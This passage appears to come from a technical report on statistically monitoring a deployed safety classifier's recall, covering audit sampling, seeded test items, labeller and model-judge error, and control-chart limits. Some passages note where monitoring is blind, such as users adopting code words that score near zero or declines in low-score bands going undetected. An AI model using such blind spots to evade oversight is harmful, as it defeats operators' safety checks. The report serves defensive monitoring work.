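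They tested the combined design on six datasets. On the one with the rarest errors (342,035 predictions, 0.44% of them wrong), the combined design with 500 labels was as precise as random sampling with 6.3 times as many, compared with 2.6 times for bands alone and 4.2 times for score weighting alone. With 2,500 labels, score weighting alone was slightly more precise than the combined design. On a small breast-cancer dataset, score weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels, and it beat the fixed design on images of handwritten digits.

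Misses in the running example are almost 900 times rarer than those errors (0.44%), so these gains may not carry over. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) shows that a small sample from each band can establish little, even when errors are more common. To estimate the recall of a program that classifies edits to detection rules, it uses 15 labelled edits from each of four groups that the program had rejected. Finding no misses among the 15 is still compatible with a miss rate of 18% in the whole group.

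Large platforms use audit samples mainly to estimate prevalence. Facebook (2019) described labelling a sample of the content that users saw. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest has labelled such a sample daily for over a year, using a language model. Pinterest selects items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change in a policy area's weekly prevalence equal to 5% to 6.5% of its mean.

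Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before using it as a weight. The first power narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with using no score, but the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as the first power did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. When they made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed right on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

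### When one score band holds most of the misses

Suppose the top 0.5% of unflagged traffic by score, about 50,000 exchanges a day, contains 80% of the misses. This band then has 40 misses a day, or one in 1,250 exchanges. The other 9.95 million unflagged exchanges have 10, or about one in a million. The table compares three ways to allocate 2,000 labels a week. Its last column shows how many labels a week each method would need to match the standard error from 100 harmful test items, which is 2.2 percentage points of recall.

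| Where the labels go | Misses found per week | Labels needed for 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged exchanges | 0.01 | 950,000 |
| Neyman allocation, 12% in the band | 0.2 | 250,000 |
| All in the band | 1.6 | 3,800, for misses in the band only |

Neyman allocation puts 88% of the labels outside the band, where misses are very rare, because that region is so large that a small error in its miss rate changes the total a lot. With 2,000 labels, the estimate for any single week is useless. Finding one miss outside the band would add almost 40,000 to that week's estimate, when the true number of misses is 350. In most weeks, the labels would include no misses from outside the band, and the estimate would be too low.

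With so few labels, an operator does better to use most of them in the band and chart the misses found there. A CUSUM chart designed to detect a doubling of that count, with a limit of 3.85, gives a false alarm about every 85 weeks and detects a sudden doubling in about five weeks. During the slow decline, the alarm comes in week 22, just after recall has fallen to 90%, if misses grow by the same proportion inside and outside the band and the counts don't vary randomly. The equivalent chart on 100 harmful test items a week took two weeks to detect the sudden change and 17 weeks to detect the slow decline. The number of misses in the band also doubles if harmful traffic doubles, so the operator has to compare it with the number of catches.

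A decline outside the band goes undetected. If recall falls from 95% to 90% because the classifier scores some new kind of harm near zero, the misses outside the band rise from 10 to 60 a day while the count inside it stays at 40. Even if all 2,000 labels went to exchanges outside the band, they would find one such miss about every 83 weeks. The band count can also fall while recall gets worse, for example when users adopt a code word and exchanges that used to score just below the threshold now score near zero.

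Labeling a few exchanges outside the band is still useful, but only for ruling out very large failures. If the operator labeled 200 of these exchanges a week for a year and found no misses, it could rule out only rates above about 2,900 misses a day, almost three times all the harmful traffic at launch. Choosing exchanges with a second model, trained on different data, may help more, because that model may give high scores to exchanges that the classifier scores near zero. But the second model can fail in the same way. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared sampling rules for monitoring the quality of a language-model product. One rule, which relied on a cheap model's predictions, never responded when that model rated bad answers too highly.

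### Seeded test items

A seeded test item has a known label, and the operator runs it through the live classifier to see whether it gets flagged. Seeded items avoid the problem that harmful exchanges are rare, because the operator decides how many harmful items to run. Each item needs labelling only once, and running a hundred a week costs almost nothing.

A fixed set of items can reveal a changed threshold, a faulty update or a bug in the software around the classifier, but not a change in what users send. If the classifier's parameters and threshold do not change, the same 100 items give the same result every week, even while recall on live traffic falls. The miss rate of the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left without retraining rose to 5.5%, but a test set from the start would have shown about 0.2% throughout.

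The operator has to add recent items to keep the set close to current traffic. These should not come only from flagged exchanges, because the current classifier already catches all of those. Better sources are misses found through audit samples, user reports and red-team exercises, which are deliberate attacks to find the system's weaknesses. But fresh items represent only kinds of harm that someone has already noticed, and one month's batch may be harder than the last. Replacing old items with harder ones raises the miss rate on the set even if live recall hasn't changed.

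*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of examples labelled by policy experts, which Pinterest uses to test its human and model labellers. For each new version of the set, the system picks items unlike those already in it. This improves coverage but deliberately overrepresents rare content, so a labeller's error rate on the set can't be taken as its error rate on live traffic. Staff test the model labeller on the newest items to see whether it copes with new content, and retest it on an older fixed version to catch technical faults. An operator could do the same with a safety classifier, using one control chart for the newest items and another for the fixed version.

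User reports are easy to collect but biased. Dobi and colleagues found that reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with the prevalence of harmful content, partly because some users do not report harmful content they were looking for. The problem is probably worse for an AI system, where the person who sees a harmful answer is often the one who asked for it. The number of reports also changes when the report button moves or the press covers a scandal. The number of failures a red team finds depends on how many people attack the system and how skilled they are, so a rise may only mean that the team has grown.

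| Input | What a chart can plot | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Misses in the high-score band, or recall if there are enough labels | Declines among exchanges with low scores |
| Fixed seeded items | Misses out of a constant number of items | Any change in traffic |
| Fresh seeded items | Misses in each new batch | Kinds of harm nobody has noticed yet |
| User reports | Reports per million exchanges | Harm that users wanted or did not recognise |
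| Red-team finds | Successes per attempt, if the attempts are standardised | How often real users succeed |

Only the audit sample represents live traffic, but it contains very few misses. Seeded items give a steadier series. A reasonable combination is to chart seeded items and the high-score band separately, and to turn red-team finds and confirmed user reports into new seeded items instead of charting how many there are.

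### Late labels

Some labels arrive within hours and others after weeks. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a human and a model label each sampled conversation independently, and a more senior reviewer settles disagreements. Difficult cases therefore take longest to label. If the classifier misses these cases more often than easy ones, the most recent weeks on a chart will always look better than they were, which can hide the start of a decline.

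A simple remedy is to plot each exchange under the week it happened, and to wait a fixed time, say two weeks, before plotting that week. Every point then has the same chance of being complete, but every detection comes two weeks later. If the chart would otherwise have signaled in week 11 of the slow decline, with the miss rate at 7.5%, the classifier would miss about 380 more exchanges during those two weeks than it would have at its launch recall.

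### Labels that the classifier prevents

A classifier can also remove evidence about its own performance. If it blocks a request before the main model answers, nobody learns whether the answer would have been harmful. Medical statisticians face a similar problem, called verification bias, when the result of a screening test determines which patients get the definitive test. An operator can judge the blocked request itself, or have the model write the answer offline without sending it to the user. Neither method works when the label depends on a later event, such as a complaint.

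Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied this problem for an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will need readmission within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may schedule a follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the readmission, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The researchers compared three criteria for raising an alarm:

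| Criterion | What has to stay true |
|---|---|
| Average performance | Among all patients, predictions of readmission and of no readmission are each right often enough |
| Subgroup performance | The same holds within each of several patient groups chosen in advance |
| Overconfidence | In no group is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a set tolerance |

They combined each criterion with two sources of data, one in which doctors choose the treatment freely and one in which a random rule with known probabilities assigns it. This makes six procedures, all versions of the CUSUM. To correct for the treatment decision, the average and subgroup criteria weight each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the patient received that treatment. When doctors choose freely, the hospital has to estimate those probabilities in a separate study before monitoring begins,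 and every kind of patient must have some chance of either treatment. The overconfidence criterion needs neither the weights nor the study. When doctors choose freely, all three criteria also rely on the assumption that the recorded data explain the doctors' choices.

The simulations introduced a sudden change after 500 patients and set the chance of a false alarm within 4,000 time points at 10%. The twelve settings varied which treatment's outcomes changed, the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points) and who was affected: all patients, a monitored group, or a group that did not match any monitored one. Feng and colleagues also ran a naive CUSUM that ignored the effect of treatment. It detected the change fastest when every patient was affected, but was one of the slowest in some other settings.

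Among the corrected procedures, the overconfidence criterion consistently detected the change best, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Neither of the other two criteria was consistently better than the other. Doctors gave fewer patients a follow-up than random treatment did, so random treatment sped up detection when the change concerned follow-up patients and slowed it when the change concerned the others. The source of data made little difference for the overconfidence criterion, so Feng and colleagues consider using it with ordinary clinical data a reasonable choice in this case.

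The simulated changes favoured this criterion, which tests for overconfident predictions. In every setting, the true risk moved towards 50%, which made the old predictions overconfident. The criterion can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated from the start, or because of a fault in one very small group.

For a safety classifier, the corresponding check is whether exchanges in each score band are harmful as often as they were at launch, measured separately for each kind of harm. An average over all harms could hide a failure in one of them. Li's experiments support this, since a test on the pooled scores never detected a slight drop in quality in a single topic at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did. However, checking more groups requires more labels, and each additional chart adds false alarms.

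Inverse weighting cannot recover outcomes that never occur, which matters more for safety classifiers than for hospitals. A doctor sometimes ignores a prediction, but when a classifier blocks every flagged request, none of them is answered. Letting a random share of flagged requests through would restore the missing outcomes, but it would mean deliberately sending out harmful answers.

### Errors by human reviewers

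People often overlook rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because a vote magnifies an error that most voters make. Harmful exchanges are rarer still in the running example, where they make up only 0.08% of the high-score band.

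This bias can inflate the estimate of recall. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful exchanges among the flags, where one in five is harmful, but only half of those in unflagged traffic. Even if they labelled every exchange, they would count 855 catches and 25 misses a day, and the estimated recall would be 97% instead of the true 95%.

Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. People also labelled practice images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and learned after each one whether they had been right. When half of the practice images were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the practice images were cancerous, pooling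 nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooling nine probabilities and then using the practice images to correct the result missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

An operator could likewise mix known harmful exchanges into the reviewers' queue. Putting flagged and unflagged exchanges in the same queue, without showing which is which, would also stop reviewers from treating the two differently. Even then, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce almost 40 false misses for every real one in the band, so a second reviewer would have to confirm each apparent miss.

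### Errors by model judges

A model judge, a language model that labels exchanges according to a written policy, makes much larger samples affordable. Li reports a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge. At that price, 100,000 labels a day, the largest sample size Dobi and colleagues list, would cost about $1,100 a week. With Neyman allocation and perfect labels, the estimate of the invented service's weekly recall would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

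The labels are not perfect, and for rare harms the judge's false positives do the most damage. Dobi and colleagues give the relation

measured share = judge's recall × true share + judge's false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

If the judge wrongly labels one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, the 700,000 weekly labels contain about 770 apparent misses, of which only about 70 are real. An operator who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true share of misses. But measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of harmless exchanges with reliable human labels. Having people check all 770 apparent misses is easier, and it is also less work than labelling 2,000 exchanges in the band.

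Human checks do not recover the misses that the judge overlooks. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers at a 1% false-positive rate. One fine-tuned model caught 40.0% of harmful cases when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy. A judge that recognises 40% of the missed exchanges would find 20 a day instead of 50, and the estimated recall would be 98%. The estimate could still track a decline if the judge's recall stayed constant. But if the judge and the classifier have similar training data, both may miss new kinds of harm.

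Sequential tests exist that combine a few human labels with many machine labels and still guarantee a bound on false alarms.

### When the judge changes

When a model judge labels the exchanges, drift in the judge looks like drift in the classifier. Suppose the team uses a model judge for its 2,000 weekly labels in the high-score band and nobody checks the results. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and perfect recall, the judge reports 3.6 misses a week, of which 1.6 are real. If the classifier's misses double, the count rises to 5.2. If the judge's false-positive rate doubles instead, the count rises to 5.6. A vendor can cause such a change by updating the judge model. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer, and in one policy area the models' recall ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above it.

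Pinterest checks its measurements by repeating them on the same items. Tian and colleagues periodically rerun the same model and prompt on the same version of the expert-labelled set that they used for the original baseline. The items and their labels have not changed, so a different result points to a fault or an unannounced change in the labelling system. After an alarm on a prevalence chart, Dobi and colleagues use the model to relabel the same sampled items, then send those that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

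For the safety classifier, the team would keep its old audit samples and have the current judge relabel ten weeks of them. If the judge has not changed, it should again label about 36 of those 20,000 exchanges as misses. If its false-positive rate has doubled, it should label about 56. One week's sample would be too small to detect the doubling, because the expected difference is only two labels.

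Li turned the idea into a continuous test. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores items from a fixed set with human labels, which a change in the product cannot affect. A separate alarm monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. If this alarm goes off before the main one, or within a set number of observations after it, the procedure attributes the change to the judge. It correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced the judge with another version of the model, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li switched to a stricter prompt. Repeating an ordinary significance test on the gap after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

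These experiments used quality scores, not rare harms. The procedure also attributes the change to the judge even if the product gets worse at the same time, so an operator who has replaced or corrected the judge still needs to relabel the recent audit samples before concluding that the classifier is unchanged.

The fixed items must also represent the judge's real work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 new items a week. The sample always has the same mix of the judge's decisions, so that weeks can be compared. It favours newer items, where the judge is most likely to make mistakes. The level of agreement required of the judge depends on how much at least three human raters disagree, since the judge cannot be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other.

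A policy change makes old labels wrong even when the judge and the classifier stay the same. Before the labellers are retested, Tian and colleagues have experts relabel the existing set under the new rules, then compare the two sets of labels to see how many items changed category. An operator who skips this step would compare misses under the new policy with a baseline from the old one.

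## Setting the baseline and the alarm limits

An operator has to estimate the launch miss rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the team runs 100 fresh harmful test items a week through the classifier for ten weeks. The estimate then has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so it has about a one in six chance of coming out at 4.3% or lower and a similar chance of coming out at 5.7% or higher. The table shows how such errors affect a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the estimated rate, with an alarm limit of 5 and 100 items a week.

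| Estimated miss rate | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 31 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 5.0% | 85 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 5.7% | 230 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

If the baseline estimate is too low, ordinary weeks look slightly worse than the baseline, and the CUSUM adds up the difference. The operator, unaware of the error, gets nearly three false alarms in 85 weeks instead of the planned one.

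### How much baseline data a chart needs

Factories customarily estimate control limits from 20 to 40 groups of about five measurements. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) traces how the recommended baseline has grown. In 1993 Quesenberry recommended about 300 single measurements, enough for charts to perform as planned on average across many users. But each user has only one baseline sample, and some samples are unrepresentative by chance. Later studies that accounted for this often recommended several thousand measurements. For charts that track a process's variability, *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation* (Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) puts the requirement at several hundred to several thousand groups, up from about 75 in early advice.

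An error in the baseline mean most affects CUSUM and EWMA charts designed to detect small shifts, because it has the same effect on the chart as a small shift. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated CUSUM charts designed to average 100 observations between false alarms. Only about half averaged at least 100. When the baseline had 50 observations, more than a fifth averaged fewer than 50 observations between false alarms.

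Rare misses make the problem worse. At a true miss rate of 1%, a baseline of 1,000 items contains about ten misses, and the standard error is almost a third of the rate. *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2013) warns that the baseline needed for a low rate is often unrealistically large, and strongly recommends charting a continuous measurement instead in that case. For a safety classifier, this could be each test item's harm score, which carries more information than whether the item passed the threshold.

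Waiting longer is a poor way to collect more data. Cutting the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 12,000 items, or more than two years at 100 a week. Recall may also start to fall right after launch. In the running example it does, so the miss rate averages 6.2% over the first ten weeks and that rate becomes the baseline. Running a large batch of items in the first week or two is safer, although a single batch cannot show how much results vary from week to week.

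The team also has to check that the baseline period was normal. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend plotting the baseline data on a chart, investigating outliers, removing those with an identified cause, and repeating this until the remaining data look stable. For example, the team should remove a week in which time-outs let requests skip the classifier, but keep a week that looks bad without an identified cause. Removing the latter would make the baseline look better than the classifier's normal performance and cause false alarms later.

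### Limits that allow for estimation error

An operator who cannot get more baseline data can widen the limits instead. One approach chooses the limit so that the time between false alarms averages the planned value over all possible baseline samples. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this can lower the limit and cause even more charts to give frequent false alarms, because a few charts with very long run lengths pull up the average. Another approach, which Does and colleagues prefer, chooses the limit so that an individual user's chart has a high probability, say 90%, of an average run length at least as long as planned.

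Gandy and Kvaløy obtain this guarantee with the bootstrap, which uses simulated samples to measure how far an estimate might be off. For the miss rate, the steps would be:

1. Estimate the rate from the real baseline, here 5% of 1,000 items.
2. Simulate many baselines of 1,000 items with a true rate of 5%, and estimate the rate from each.
3. For each simulated estimate, calculate the limit an operator would set by trusting it, and the limit that would really give 85 weeks between false alarms.
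4. Find the shortfall between these two limits that only 10% of the simulations exceed, and add it to the real chart's limit.

This raises the limit from 5 to about 7. Detecting a sudden doubling then takes about 290 items instead of 194. In the slow decline, without random variation, the alarm comes between weeks 18 and 19 instead of in week 17. Detection also slowed only slightly in Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations.

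The guarantee depends on the simulated data resembling the real data. When Gandy and Kvaløy assumed a normal distribution for strongly skewed data, the charts missed their target. Resampling the baseline observations worked better, especially with 500 of them. Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga report in *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths* that charts of counts do not always need the adjustment, so it is worth calculating the shortfall before widening the limits.

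### Why textbook limits fail on large traffic

The usual chart for a proportion, the p-chart, takes its limits from the binomial distribution. It assumes that every exchange on every day has the same probability of being flagged. With 5,000 flags a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 71, which puts the limits at about 4,790 and 5,210.

Real traffic varies more than that. A school holiday or a news story changes what people ask, so the flag rate can change even when the classifier works as before. If these changes have a standard deviation of 5%, or 250 flags, the total standard deviation is √(71² + 250²) = 260. About 41% of ordinary days then fall outside the p-chart's limits.

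This excess variation, known as overdispersion, matters more as traffic grows, because chance variation shrinks relative to the total count while the swings stay at 5%. At 50 flags a day, chance gives a standard deviation of 7.1 flags and a 5% swing adds only 2.5, so the textbook limits are nearly right. The typical sign of overdispersion is a p-chart with very narrow limits and points scattered far outside them.

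Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes a correction that measures the variation instead of assuming it. For day i, with nᵢ exchanges and flag rate pᵢ, the operator calculates

σᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ)

zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ

where p̄ is the average flag rate. If the binomial assumption held, the z values would have a standard deviation of 1. Laney estimates their actual standard deviation, σ_z, as the average absolute difference between successive z values divided by 1.128, and sets the limits at

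p̄ ± 3σᵢσ_z

In the example, σ_z is about 3.7, which puts the limits near 4,220 and 5,780 flags. A doubling of harmful traffic raises the count to 5,950, which still crosses the upper limit on most days. The slow decline lowers the count by only 50 in five months, a fifth of one standard deviation, so the chart doesn't detect it. Wider limits remove the false alarms but don't make the flag count more informative. Correcting for changes in the mix of requests can remove some of the swings in the count.

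Results on test items can also be overdispersed. If the weekly 100 items are ten variants of each of ten prompts, and the classifier treats all variants of a prompt alike, the batch holds only ten independent results. The standard deviation of the weekly miss rate is then 6.9 percentage points instead of 2.2. If the same items are used every week, their results do not vary while the classifier stays the same, so binomial limits are far too wide and even one changed verdict is worth investigating.

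### Weekly cycles and autocorrelation

Laney's correction relies on differences between successive days, which a weekly cycle distorts. Suppose the service averages 5,300 flags a day on weekdays and 4,250 on weekends, or 5,000 overall. The jumps into and out of each weekend inflate the estimate of σ_z, which widens the limits to about 1,350 flags on either side of the average. If harmful traffic doubles, a typical weekday count rises to 6,250, still within those limits. Comparing each day with the average for the same day of the week brings the limits back to about 780 flags on either side.

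Weekly totals also remove the cycle. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that adding up data over time reduces noise and autocorrelation but loses information, and advise against aggregating too much. A week is short enough for detecting a decline that takes months but too long for detecting a broken release, so a daily chart remains useful.

Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring points to resemble each other. For example, a news story that raises today's flag rate probably raises tomorrow's too. This makes the differences between successive days small, so limits estimated from those differences are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the estimated standard deviation is 29% too low, and 3.4% of ordinary days fall outside the limits instead of 0.27%. A CUSUM or EWMA chart also accumulates a run of similar days as if each day were separate evidence.

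The usual remedy for autocorrelation is to fit a time-series model that forecasts each point from the previous ones, and to chart the forecast errors. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise splitting the baseline, using the earlier part to fit the model and the later part to set the limits. But such a model partly adapts to the change the operator wants to detect. If it predicts that a fraction φ of yesterday's deviation will persist, a lasting shift of size δ moves the forecast errors by δ on the first day and by only (1 − φ)δ after that. With φ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the original data moves the forecast errors by only 0.58 of their own standard deviation after the first day. Charting the original data with wider limits, set by simulation, avoids this loss but also slows detection.

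### Many charts at once

To see failures in one language or one kind of harm, an operator may want separate charts for, say, ten harm categories in five languages. If each of the 50 charts has a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per point, the chance of at least one false alarm at any time point is

1 − 0.9973⁵⁰ = 12.6%

if the charts are independent. The expected number is 0.135 per time point, which makes about seven false alarms a year with weekly points and 49 with daily ones. Charts that share exchanges tend to give false alarms together, so there are fewer separate incidents, but the expected number of alarms is the same.

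An operator with fifty charts can keep their combined false-alarm rate at that of a single chart by setting each chart's rate to a fiftieth of that value. On a Shewhart chart, this widens the limits from 3 to 4.04 standard deviations. The average wait for an alarm after a shift of three standard deviations then rises from two points to almost seven.

A CUSUM loses less sensitivity, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with its limit. The allowance for false alarms also need not be split equally among the charts. The table gives approximate figures for the CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the miss rate, when the whole set of charts may give one false alarm in 85 weeks.

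| Share of the false-alarm budget | Limit | Items to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One chart has all of it | 5.0 | 194 |
| 50 charts have equal shares | 8.9 | 381 |
| Five priority charts divide half | 7.3 | 303 |
| The other 45 charts divide the other half | 9.5 | 409 |

Favouring the five most dangerous categories lets their charts detect degradation 78 items sooner and delays the others by only 28 items. Labelling is the larger burden, since 50 charts with 100 items each need 5,000 labelled items a week. Labelling fewer items per chart would lengthen every delay proportionally and make each baseline estimate less certain.

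The team can also keep the charts sensitive and confirm each alarm with new items before acting. Suppose it runs 400 fresh items from the affected category and treats the alarm as confirmed if the classifier misses at least 29. The team would then dismiss about 97% of false alarms and keep about 97% of those caused by a real doubling of the miss rate, but it would often dismiss alarms caused by a small decline. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend ranking alarms that arrive together so that the team deals with the most critical first.

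### A fixed or a rolling reference

A chart can compare each new result with the fixed launch baseline or with a rolling reference, such as the average of the previous ten weeks. The choice matters most when the classifier declines slowly. If the miss rate climbs by 0.23 points a week, it stays about 1.3 points above the average of the previous ten weeks, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of one week's result. The gap from the launch baseline grows to 5 points after five months and 12 after a year. A CUSUM with the rolling reference would still raise occasional alarms, but anyone who investigated one would find the classifier only slightly worse than it was a month earlier.

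For this reason, Dudley and Michelson (2026), in *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, warn against software that recalculates limits with every new point. They compare such software to a thermostat that resets its target temperature at each reading while the room slowly heats up.

The case for updating the baseline is that baselines are small and services change. In *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) point out that more data reduce the estimation error, although undetected bad periods can then contaminate the estimate. A fixed reference also becomes outdated. If a new product harmlessly raises the flag rate by 10%, a CUSUM of the flag rate will keep raising alarms until someone resets it. Does and colleagues note that people who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the chart.

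Intermediate schemes update the reference with a delay, so that an alarm has time to go off before bad data enter the estimate. If the ten-week reference always ends half a year before the current data, the gap between the two during the slow decline settles at about 7 points, which a CUSUM detects easily. But a harmless change then also causes alarms for half a year.

The operator can also use both a rolling reference and the launch baseline. The flag rate can move for many harmless reasons, so a rolling reference suits it and serves as a check for sudden changes. The miss rate on test items has few harmless reasons to move, apart from an unusually hard batch, so it belongs on a chart with the launch baseline. If a policy change forces a new baseline for the miss rate, the team can run the old and new test sets side by side for a few weeks and record how much recall the classifier had already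 lost. Without that record, each reset hides the loss up to that point.

Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that more frequent false alarms are a reason to check whether the baseline still fits. But the early alarms from a slow decline can look just like false ones, and a team that widens the limits in response accepts the decline as normal. Before widening them, the team should label enough additional items to rule out a real decline.

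### Limits for individual labelled exchanges

A team with labels for individual exchanges can also chart how well the classifier's probabilities fit those labels. Maximum likelihood training chooses the parameters that make the training labels as probable as possible, so the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to those parameters averages zero over the training data. This gradient is called the score vector (unrelated to the harm score). If the relation between inputs and labels later changes, its average usually moves away from zero. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed monitoring the whole vector with an EWMA. This can reveal concept drift before the error rate rises, but an alarm does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become worse.

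An older method fits the model on one part of the data and sets the control limit from the rest. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) shows that this method fails for small samples. With 2,000 data points in total and a planned false-alarm rate of 0.001 per observation, the actual rate exceeded 0.06. For a planned rate that low, the method generally needs at least 10,000 cases to set the limit, in addition to those used to fit the model.

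Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes. An outer loop resamples the training data and refits the model, which shows how much the fitted parameters could have varied. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original cases, and an inner loop draws from these to simulate future traffic. Because the left-out set is small, its own average varies and makes the simulated chart too variable. The excess grows as the chart runs, and after several hundred observations the variance is too large by a factor of about

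(λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n) / (λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n)

where n is the number of training cases and λ is the EWMA's weight. For λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000 this is 1.25, compared with only about 1.01 after ten observations. The method calculates the factor for each point in time and divides it out. The false-alarm rate then stayed close to 0.001, both for a simple linear model and for a small neural network.

To monitor a safety classifier, the method needs the classifier's gradients, which many hosted services don't provide, and a label for every plotted exchange. It also refits the model many times, 100 in the linear example. The false-alarm rate applies to each observation. At 2,000 labels a week, a rate of 0.001 would put two exchanges a week above the limit on average, usually in clusters, so an operator would need a much lower rate.

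Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, instead limit the probability of any false alarm over a whole monitoring period. Their CUSUM adds up score vectors and takes the largest total over all starting points. It compares each new case with a baseline estimated only from earlier cases. To set the limits, they keep the actual sequence of predictions, simulate outcomes as if nothing had changed, and calculate a chart for each simulation. They choose each limit so that the share of simulated charts that have given an alarm follows a schedule fixed in advance. The limits therefore adapt when the mix of patients changes.

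The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, trained on patients from January 2018 to May 2019. The first 200 patients after training served as the baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The chart gave an alarm in late 2020, which indicated that predicted risks no longer matched how often patients became ill. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and COVID-19 had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were, so the cause remains uncertain. A version that the researchers kept retraining gave no alarm, but they began monitoring it only in October 2020, so the two results are not directly comparable.

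The growing baseline in this method is a compromise between a fixed and a rolling reference. When results decline steadily, the average of all past results falls half as fast, so the chart shows about half of the loss. The false-alarm guarantee also requires an end date, so an operator who monitors indefinitely would have to start a new false-alarm budget each year or so.

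## Separating a change in traffic from a change in the classifier

The miss rate can rise even if the classifier hasn't become worse at any kind of exchange. In the running example, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges a day at launch are in English and 200 are in other languages, which the classifier misses more often. Over five months, the mix shifts until most harmful exchanges are in other languages, so the overall miss rate rises.

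| | Harmful at launch | Caught | Harmful after five months | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 776 | 300 | 291 | 97% both times |
| Other languages | 200 | 174 | 700 | 609 | 87% both times |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 900 | 95%, then 90% |

Recall is unchanged in both groups, but overall recall has fallen by five points and daily misses have risen from 50 to 100, as in the slow decline. A change in the mix can also hide a real drop in recall. If recall falls by one point in each group while English grows from 80% to 90% of harmful traffic, overall recall stays at 95%.

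The 50 extra misses a day are real, so overall recall is the right figure for judging how much harm reaches users, but it is a misleading measure of the classifier. A team that relied on it might roll back a release that works as well as the old one but happened to launch when traffic became harder. Rolling back would not reduce the misses, but training on more examples in other languages would help.

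### Comparing each case with its expected risk

Hospitals have the same problem, because experienced surgeons tend to get the sicker patients. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) compare each patient's outcome with that patient's predicted risk. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre from 1992 to 1998, and used the first two years to estimate how the probability of death within 30 days depended on the Parsonnet score, a standard rating that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other facts known before the operation. The predicted probability ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

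An 86% probability cannot double, so the chart tests for a change in the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of death. To detect odds R times as high, each case changes the CUSUM by

death: ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

survival: −ln(1 − p + Rp)

With R = 2, the death of a patient with the lowest risk adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

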